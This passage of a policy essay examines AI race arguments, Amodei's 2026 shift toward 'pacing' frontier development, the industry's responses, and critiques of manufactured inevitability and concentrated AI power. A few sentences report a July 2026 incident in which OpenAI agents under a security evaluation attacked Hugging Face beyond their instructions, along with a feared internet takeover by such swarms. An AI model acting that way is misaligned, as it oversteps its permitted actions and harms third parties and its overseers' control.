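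Two of the game's assumptions are open to dispute. One is that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing side by side. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI rather than fall behind. If the payoff for holding back while a rival races is −3 before accidents instead of 1, a country facing L = 2 needs to be more than five-sixths sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. A government that dreads domination may therefore race even if it takes the accident risk seriously and thinks its rival will probably hold back.

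The game's other assumption, that one racer is as dangerous as two, favours racing. Two racers have less time for safety work and more reason to cut corners. If one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 2 and a second raises that loss to 4, restraint is better whatever the rival does, since a country facing a racing rival gets −1 by holding back and −2 by racing. Aschenbrenner would deny that this describes the United States, because he expects a careful leader to make the race safer. Whether he is right depends on how governments and companies behave under pressure, and the fact that a rival is racing does not settle that.

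### The critique of race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of new technologies at Cambridge, gave an early assessment of the risks of race talk as well as those of an actual race. Such talk can do damage before any race exists. One risk they identified is that developers cut corners to finish first. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further, arguing that the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, was the real danger to each country because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

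By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was making a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, long extracts of which appear in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the idea of a contest between America and China for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." A race requires at least two competitors who are trying to win, and in his view the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Many who promote the idea of a race with China stand to gain from it through investment or looser regulation.

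Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that governments disagree about the stakes. Some officials expect superintelligence soon, while others regard AI as an ordinary technology that their country should be good at. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the bombs were. This is a serious problem for any agreement, and it complicates his claim that the race is a fiction. Governments that see AI as an ordinary strategic industry will still compete over it, as he recognises, and will take some of the same steps as governments racing to superintelligence.

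There is a little evidence that American race talk affects opinion in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at one meeting cannot show how much the rhetoric changed Chinese policy, but it fits the game, in which a statement meant for voters at home lowers a foreign government's estimate of q.

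Other critics object to the race metaphor itself. Contributors to Lawfare argue that competition over AI has no finish line, because military capabilities keep accumulating and rivals quickly copy each other's discoveries. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly faults the Action Plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. If they are right, a lead is worth less than race advocates suppose, because it won't last. People who expect AI systems to improve their own successors can answer that a small lead could then grow too quickly for rivals to catch up. Whether the contest has a finish line therefore depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

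### The missile gap

Governments have been wrong about a race before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the misjudgment worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap".

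The missile gap was in America's favour. Satellite photographs showed very few Soviet launch sites, and in September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number in operation was probably about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, and the crisis that followed brought both countries close to nuclear war.

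Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where technology companies do much of the lobbying. They compare these companies to past groups that had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say, as many in the Air Force did.

But the Soviet Union was trying to build intercontinental missiles during the supposed missile gap, and by the early 1970s it had more of them than the United States. The American estimates were badly wrong about numbers and dates, but much less wrong about what the Soviet leadership eventually wanted. Whether the American build-up provoked the later Soviet one is still disputed. So the case shows that a false belief about a race can have dangerous effects, but it doesn't show that the rival would have stayed weak if nobody had raised the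 alarm.

### A rival's capabilities are real

Defenders of the race view can argue that a prudent government should plan for what its rival could do, because a country's leaders can change their intentions in a single meeting, while data centres and trained engineers take years to assemble. Chinese companies build very capable models, whatever anyone says about a race. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, cites a common estimate that put China's best models about seven months behind America's. He adds that Chinese developers narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers.

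This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dropping the word "race" would end the competition, but it is weaker as an argument for racing. A rival's capabilities affect the payoffs in the game by determining how much it could gain from racing. But when the accident risk is substantial, the choice between restraint and racing depends on how likely the rival is to race, which its capabilities don't determine. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American story takes hold.

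Distillation also weakens the case for racing somewhat. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, faster American progress speeds them up too, and an American slowdown would leave them with less to learn from. The United States would then lose less by restraining itself than it would against a rival that worked alone, though it would still lose something because Chinese companies also do their own research.

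In 1961, American leaders could count Khrushchev's launchers, so they did not have to choose between trusting him and assuming the worst. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that existing tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Without better ways to check what a rival is doing, a mistaken belief about an AI race could last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

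## The view that AI is coming anyway, so careful companies should build it

Companies have their own version of the race argument. If others will build advanced AI anyway, a company that stays out doesn't stop the technology and gives up influence over how it turns out. The replaceability argument, as this is known, concludes that a company that cares about safety should take part. It assumes that rivals would soon replace any developer who left. People who accept it may think AI is extremely dangerous, and often give that danger as their reason for building it.

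### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015 the two men and several colleagues announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company.

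In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the thinking behind Anthropic. He believes that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it, so one careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. Rivals could adopt the safety methods it published, and its AI systems could help defend against carelessly built ones. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

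OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each time, the argument that someone else would build AI anyway led to another strong competitor.

### When taking part makes things worse

Suppose rivals alone would create a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a careful company then joins them. Its safety methods and example lower the chance by 3 percentage points, but its competition makes everyone hurry, which adds 5. The chance rises to 22 per cent, even if the company's own models are the safest available. If its competition had added only 1 point, the chance would have fallen to 18 per cent. The argument therefore holds only if the company's safety methods and example lower the risk by more than its competition raises it.

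These invented figures also show why people disagree about real companies. The 20 per cent has to be the chance without the careful company, taking into account what its engineers and investors would do instead. If they would have joined rivals and caused 4 of the 5 extra points anyway, the chance without the company is 24 per cent, not 20, and the company lowers it to 22. But several founders may reason the same way, and three companies that each add a net 2 points would raise the original 20 per cent to 26.

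Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic. Amodei's hiring story is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, but companies that watch a competitor closely enough to do that will probably copy its technical advances too. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

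The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can push others towards better safety from second place. If a close follower cut the risk by 2 percentage points and added only 1, the chance of disaster would be 19 per cent, compared with the leader's 22. The replaceability argument may therefore justify having a careful company but not its attempt to lead.

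Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The promise is honourable but hard to reconcile with the replaceability argument, because if rivals would carry on regardless, a careful company's influence would matter most when AI was most dangerous. The promise makes sense if a company should refuse to take part in some things whatever its rivals do, or if its leaving would slow them down.

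### Amodei's change of position

On 26 January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage for humanity. The essay calls stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company declined to build it, he argues, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop.

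Even if powerful AI has been certain since the transistor was invented in 1947, we would still know little about when it must arrive. A slowdown could affect whether that happens in 2027 or 2045. Amodei's better reasons concern rivals, and they left room for what he called "a slight moderation". Democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He also expected that stronger measures might become justified if evidence of danger grew.

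He was less fatalistic about disaster. The same essay calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling.

By June, Amodei wanted much more from government. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold and government power to block unsafe releases.

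In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Amodei (2026) cited this attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for changing his mind. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

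His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

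Amodei calls this pacing, meaning that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He still thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument that a pause would have been of little use is separate from his January claim that nobody could bring about a substantial slowdown.

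Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but his plan may not provide that much time. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he limits pacing within democracies to the length of America's lead over China. If that lead is about seven months, democracies acting alone could gain no more than that. Any more time would have to come from chip controls that lengthened the lead or from an agreement with China. Parrack, who stresses computing power, would object to measuring the lead in months at all.

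*Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Its five principles would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also prevent AI development from becoming fully self-improving and limit the overall pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that one provision would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or releases. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits.

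| | January | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | Untenable | Not what he proposes | Infeasible and undesirable |
| A slowdown | Slight moderation at most | Necessary | Necessary, with limits set by law |
| Main tools | Chip controls and limited rules | Evaluators and agreements between companies | Legislation on five principles |
| China | No way to persuade it to stop | Try to coordinate | Try to coordinate and keep chip controls |

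Amodei therefore changed his mind about how urgent a slowdown was, what researchers could do with the extra time, and how much governments should compel companies to do. He still does not favour a halt, and he still thinks that democracies must stay ahead and that Anthropic should keep building AI.

### The employees' letter and the other companies

Amodei's September essay took its central phrase from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by employees of the leading AI companies. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the total later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Because competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate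 slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In terms of the game between racing countries, each company learns that its rivals might also prefer mutual restraint, which makes restraint less risky. Signers give up very little, though, so the signatures should make each company only somewhat more confident that its rivals prefer restraint.

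Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter through their official accounts. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts this with the 2023 call for a pause, which came from outside the leading companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied the same day that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous.

The response to Amodei's essay on 12 September was faster still. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that afternoon and promised to admit evaluators too. In the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's agreement was less of a change in position than it seemed. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that Musk had also signed the 2023 letter. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

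Others in the industry disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that every laboratory already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Neither man answers the main worry of those who want coordination, which is that liability may give a company good reason to prevent harm from its own products but no reason to trust that a rival will wait.

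### Who sets the pace, and who gains

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but that companies still should not be trusted with the job. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which would ask the government to require practices it had already adopted. He doubts the proposal for embedded evaluators most. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government power. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits at Anthropic and earns a fifth of what people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the arrangement to be closer to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

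*Part 2* answers some of this. In it, Amodei asks Congress for binding law, arguing that nothing else would ensure that every company complied. *Part 2* doesn't settle who should write the law or who should employ and pay the evaluators. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but made a similar complaint, that control could not belong to "a handful of entities".

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but firms making small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million.

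A computing threshold like the one Amodei proposed in June would largely answer this objection. It would exempt small custom models, and a start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would already have to raise far more than $20 million for chips. But the threshold would not cover whatever dangers small models pose, which safety advocates have warned about for years.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss when it concerns which companies stay ahead. A limit that slows every company equally helps the leader keep its lead, and Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, complains that the phrase "the frontier" therefore "functions like a moat". Agreements between the companies could cause similar harm, since competitors who jointly limit their output are usually breaking antitrust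 law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". These are good reasons for an independent regulator to set the limits, but a limit can still help prevent an accident even if Anthropic profits from it.

### Asking for a slowdown while continuing

On the night of Amodei's September essay, Sacks tested OpenAI and Anthropic's sincerity by daring them to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Anthropic had already answered such dares by arguing that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) reproduces this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the essay of the same name.

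The replaceability argument is a fair defence up to a point. A company can consistently support a collective slowdown while it keeps building, just as someone can support a tax increase without sending the treasury extra money. But a company that never intends to slow down would also keep building and could say the same things, so outsiders have to look at what each company gives up to tell them apart.

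The record here is mixed. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic continued to prepare its own share sale, which Karpf takes as proof that Amodei's fears come second to his commercial ambitions. But by the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, postponed some releases and delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

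The defence is also weaker for Anthropic than for most companies. Karpf describes it as currently winning the race, and a leader is harder to replace than a follower. If the next company is three months behind, the leader's withdrawal could delay a new capability by about three months, which is short but twice the delay that Anthropic chose. The delay could be longer if followers depend on the leader's results.

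### Did the inevitability claim fail?

The events of 2026 do not refute the claim that AI is coming anyway. Amodei still believes it, and nobody has yet tested his view that a halt is infeasible. His reversal on slowing is only partial, and mostly concerns what he wants governments to do. In his January essay, he already left room for democracies to use a lead to be more careful. In September he made this the immediate priority, and in November he asked for laws to enforce it.

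Still, what company leaders want affects what is possible. When the head of a leading laboratory says that companies will not slow down, he is partly predicting his own behaviour. In January Amodei wrote that there was so much money in AI that even simple restraints were hard to adopt. Eight months later, after one alarming but nearly harmless incident, he and three of his main competitors had publicly endorsed a slower pace. The judgement that slowing down was "fundamentally untenable" had relied too heavily on the political mood of the previous few years.

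Someone who agreed with the January essay could reply that endorsements are easy. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's call, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. A binding limit that stayed in force even when it made a company lose its lead would be much stronger evidence against the claim. So far the clearest case of a company actually slowing down is Anthropic's six-week delay, which no law or agreement required its rivals to match.

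## The view that inevitability is manufactured and protects concentrated power

For fifty years, critics have pointed out that the people who call a technology inevitable are often the ones making it happen. They argue that companies and governments produce inevitability through how they talk, sell and spend, and that doing so protects whoever already controls the technology.

### The tranquilizer and the tomato harvester

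Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, turned against much of his own field in the 1960s. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was shocked that users thought it understood them. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they do. L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and moral life, quotes the book at length in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*.

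Weizenbaum had heard a university officer defend an unpopular policy by asking what good a moral stand would have done. This is the replaceability argument on a small scale. Weizenbaum replied that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself, an answer that won't persuade anyone who judges acts by their results. He also thought people most often need courage in small settings, where they worry about their careers, and this is harder to dismiss. As with the five companies considered earlier, a hundred engineers refusing together could stop a project, even though one engineer's refusal may change little.

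The political theorist Langdon Winner was more interested in machines that nobody had treated as a political decision. From the late 1940s, University of California researchers developed a harvester that cut tomato plants, shook off the fruit and loaded it for the cannery. They also bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) reports that the harvester saved five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but each one cost more than $50,000. If the saving excludes the purchase price, a grower had to harvest at least 7,000 tons to recover it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

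Two researchers who studied the dispute concluded that the inventors had not intended to concentrate the industry. But public universities had spent decades on research that happened to suit large farms, and people who objected looked like enemies of technology. When lawyers for farm workers sued, the university replied that accepting their case would end all research with any practical use.

Winner distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its design. The harvester's electronic sorters, for example, were added later and changed the balance of wealth and power again. Even if farms were bound to mechanise, that would not have settled whom the machines should suit. Growers had strong reasons to mechanise, especially after the bracero programme, which had supplied them with cheap Mexican labour, ended in 1964. But Congress chose to let the programme expire,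 and the university could still have put public money into smaller machines or into help for the workers who lost their jobs.

### Sentences without a decision-maker

The sentence "AI will transform work" leaves out employers. If the speaker instead says "Insurers will use AI to handle claims with fewer staff", a listener can ask which insurers, who agreed to it and what will happen to the staff.

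Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has collected such sentences. She studies what she calls surveillance capitalism, the business of turning records of people's behaviour into predictions that companies can sell. In 2009 the public learned that Google kept search histories indefinitely. Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, explained that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff (2019) calls this misdirection, since it presents a commercial choice as a technical necessity. She calls the wider attitude "inevitabilism", which a review in New Frame describes as a feeling of certainty that discourages creativity and resistance. Smith School of Business' *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling* quotes her view that talk of inevitability is meant "to render us helpless and passive".

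But Zuboff's own correction has the same fault. She replaces one abstraction with another when she writes that "search engines do not retain, but surveillance capitalism does". Google's executives decided to keep the data. She does name them elsewhere in the article, and reports that Larry Page opposed anything that might endanger the company's ability to gather data.

Other critics object to describing AI systems as acting or deciding. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) argues that such descriptions divert attention from the companies and public authorities that build, buy and use the systems. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a similar case about policy language. Rehak also argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, and that their behavior results mainly from design decisions. This is harder to maintain after the July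 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did things nobody had told them to do. But his point about responsibility still holds, because OpenAI built the agents and chose to run the evaluation.

*Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. As a practical remedy, Bender suggests replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "automation", then asking what someone is automating and why, who benefits, who might suffer, and what recourse those people have.

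The claim that "AI will transform work" leaves out who decides. That may be reasonable shorthand when thousands of employers are each likely to adopt a tool, just as economists say that demand will fall without naming the buyers. The claim is still a forecast about employers' choices, which a tax or a labour law could change.

### Deployment before debate

Sacasas started using the phrase "manufactured inevitability" in 2025, when he read that Ohio State University would require its students to use AI. Purdue University later made competence with AI a condition of graduating. He found it odd that people who were sure AI would triumph were working so hard to impose it. A reader of The Convivial Society compared this to John Stuart Mill's argument that if women were unfit for the professions, nobody would need to exclude them. Similarly, nobody should need to require a tool that everyone will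 adopt anyway.

The comparison is clever, but universities also require writing courses, and that doesn't mean writing is useless. A requirement may only mean that officials think students underrate a skill. Sacasas's better reason for suspicion is that universities stand to receive substantial funding from AI companies.

Companies often deploy AI unannounced, by switching on a feature in software that people already use. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes cloud companies that automatically upgraded business customers to AI features and raised the price. Employees arrange their work around the feature, and the vendor can then report millions of users. Managers elsewhere worry about being left behind, a fear that Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, consider central to AI hype. By the time a legislature considers the feature,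 removing it would disrupt thousands of offices.

User numbers for a feature that is switched on by default show little about demand. A better test would be how many people switched it on if it were off by default. Some AI products pass something like this test. ChatGPT did not come preinstalled in its first months, and people signed up in enormous numbers.

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff describes the pattern in four stages. A company takes what it wants until somebody objects (incursion), and the public gets used to the practice while complaints move slowly through courts and agencies (habituation). The company then makes some concessions (adaptation) and continues in a slightly different form (redirection). One of her examples is Street View, which Google launched in 2007 without asking the people whose homes it photographed.

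The reviewer in New Frame writes that this cycle "always seems to benefit the corporation in the end". In Germany the cycle took much longer. About 244,000 households asked Google to blur their homes on Street View, and in 2011 the company stopped publishing new street pictures there until 2023. German resistance did not stop Street View elsewhere, but twelve years is a long delay for a product Google had already launched.

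### From promise to data centre

Since the 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied how forecasts about technology affect what people build. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how a promise becomes a requirement. Someone says a technology will be possible and important. Investors and officials then put it on their agendas, engineers accept its milestones as targets, and anyone who misses a target seems to be failing at something that was bound to happen. In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Gina Neff (2025) calls leaders' efforts to shape a technology's use in this way "futuring work". Neff's example is the British government, which has presented AI mainly as a source of economic growth, although people could also imagine it serving play or democracy.

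Brennan and colleagues similarly argue that the claim that AGI is always about to arrive keeps money flowing into data centres and gives talk about AI "a veneer of inevitability".

Stargate, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI, shows how this can work. On 21 January 2025, President Trump introduced it at the White House with Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. They promised to spend $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, although they had not yet raised most of the money. They said the project would secure American leadership in AI.

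The promise helped the partners raise the money. That spring SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. By September, Oracle had reportedly agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over about five years, more than twenty times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025. Oracle's shares rose about a third in one day, and the company then borrowed $18 billion. Part of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running, and the partners announced five more.

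These commitments then became a reason to ask for public help. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. In November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the government might guarantee some of the borrowing. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees. In June, Brennan and colleagues had warned that AI companies were becoming "too big to fail".

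Stargate largely fits the critics' sequence, but builders had started work at Abilene in 2024, before the White House announcement, so the promise enlarged an existing programme. OpenAI also had many paying customers. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon. That judgement has held up poorly, since AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, although OpenAI was still losing money in the autumn of 2026.

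Once a data centre exists, its owner can have good reasons to keep it running even if it was a mistake to build. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. Building it makes sense only if it will earn at least $3 billion a year, enough to cover the running costs and recover $2 billion of the construction cost. Once it is built, the $10 billion can't be recovered by closing it, so the owner should keep it open if it earns anything over $1 billion a year. This is lock-in, where past investment and habit make it very hard to change course. It can happen without deception or an irrational attachment to money already spent.

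But chips age quickly, so every few years their owners have to decide whether to pay the full cost of replacing them. Lock-in is therefore weaker for AI than for a dam or a railway, although the buildings, power lines and debts last longer than the chips.

Governments have also abandoned AI programmes after spending heavily on them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. Brennan and colleagues report that the initiative spent a billion dollars and failed even by its own standards. They offer this as a warning about wasted money, but it also shows that a programme can end despite a grand promise, a foreign rival and large public funding.

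### How concentrated AI is

Critics often speak of concentrated power without distinguishing companies from countries, but the table separates the two. Its cloud computing figure comes from Neff, its stock market figure from Brennan and colleagues, and its figure for the share of large models from the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which credits Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The model counts and the investment totals by country also come from that index.

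| | Among companies | Among countries |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and their affiliates trained over 70% of the models that used the most computing (2025) | American institutions produced 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3 (2024) |
| Cloud computing | Two companies control 55% of world capacity (January 2025) | Both are American |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines that print them (2025) | The United States leads in design, Taiwan in manufacturing and the Netherlands in these machines |
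| Investment | Seven technology companies account for over 30% of the S&P 500 share index (June 2025) | Private AI investment came to $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China (2024) |

The first figure depends heavily on which companies count as "affiliates". Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, but both developers also compete with their backers. If OpenAI and Anthropic count as separate, frontier models look less concentrated than the chips that run them. The stock market figure is only a rough guide, because the seven companies include Apple and Tesla, whose value depends mostly on products other than AI.

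Policies can affect the concentration of power in companies and in countries differently. A court could split an American cloud company in half without reducing America's share of the world's computing. Restrictions on selling chips to China are meant to protect the American lead, but they cost Nvidia sales. Describing AI development as a race between countries makes this distinction easy to miss. Brennan and colleagues argue that companies use the contest with China to present policies that help them as help for the country, and to win tax exemptions for data centres in towns that may not want them.

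### Does it matter who benefits?

A claim can serve the person making it and still be true, so a chief executive who benefits from forecasting AGI may still be right.

A speaker's motives affect how much their claim should change your estimate. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody can stop AGI. Executives with money at stake might say that nobody can stop it 90 per cent of the time if that were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from one of them should raise your estimate only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If a disinterested expert would say it 90 per cent of the time when true but only 30 per cent when false, hearing it from that expert should raise your estimate to 75 per cent. The critics are right that the public should discount what companies say about inevitability, but discounting a claim leaves your estimate roughly where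 it was and does not show that the claim is false.

Critics' claims warrant the same skepticism, because critics have books to sell and causes to promote. *Prophets of Inevitability* mentions the lecture fees and book contracts that forecasters earn, but MIT Technology Review does not add that people also make money by predicting disaster.

Bender and Hanna go further and treat warnings as hype too. They argue that talk of machines that might kill everyone makes the companies look powerful and distracts from present harms. For example, police in Detroit relied on facial recognition and arrested Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two innocent Black people. Williams's young daughters watched his arrest, and Woodruff was eight months pregnant. These harms are real, and police departments could act on them now. But if promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both count as marketing,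 almost nothing a company says can count as evidence against the theory. And if the industry profits from fear, it is odd that Andreessen's firm has funded campaigns against laws based on that fear.

Bender and Hanna also doubt that the technology can do what its makers promise. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2025), they mock a scenario in which AGI arrives by 2027. AI systems have since become much more capable than such critics expected. Brennan and colleagues avoid this weakness in their main argument, which they say holds "whether or not the technology even works well". If AI works very well, it matters more who controls it.

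### Economies of scale

Concentration may result more from costs than from anything companies say. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with one million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. The larger company can charge less, attract more customers and pay for a bigger model next time. The history of cloud computing also supports this explanation. Amazon began renting out computing power in the 2000s, long before AGI became a common selling point, and Neff attributes Amazon's position to an early decision to supply other companies with infrastructure.

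In one response to this, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that some costs rise with size, such as those of coordination and adapting to local conditions, and that the industry prefers one universal model to many specialised ones because of a belief about scale. The article compares this to preferring a single model for all cancers to a set of specific treatments. The argument may be right about some services, but it is less convincing about frontier models, because a customer can often adapt a general model to local needs much more cheaply than train a new one.

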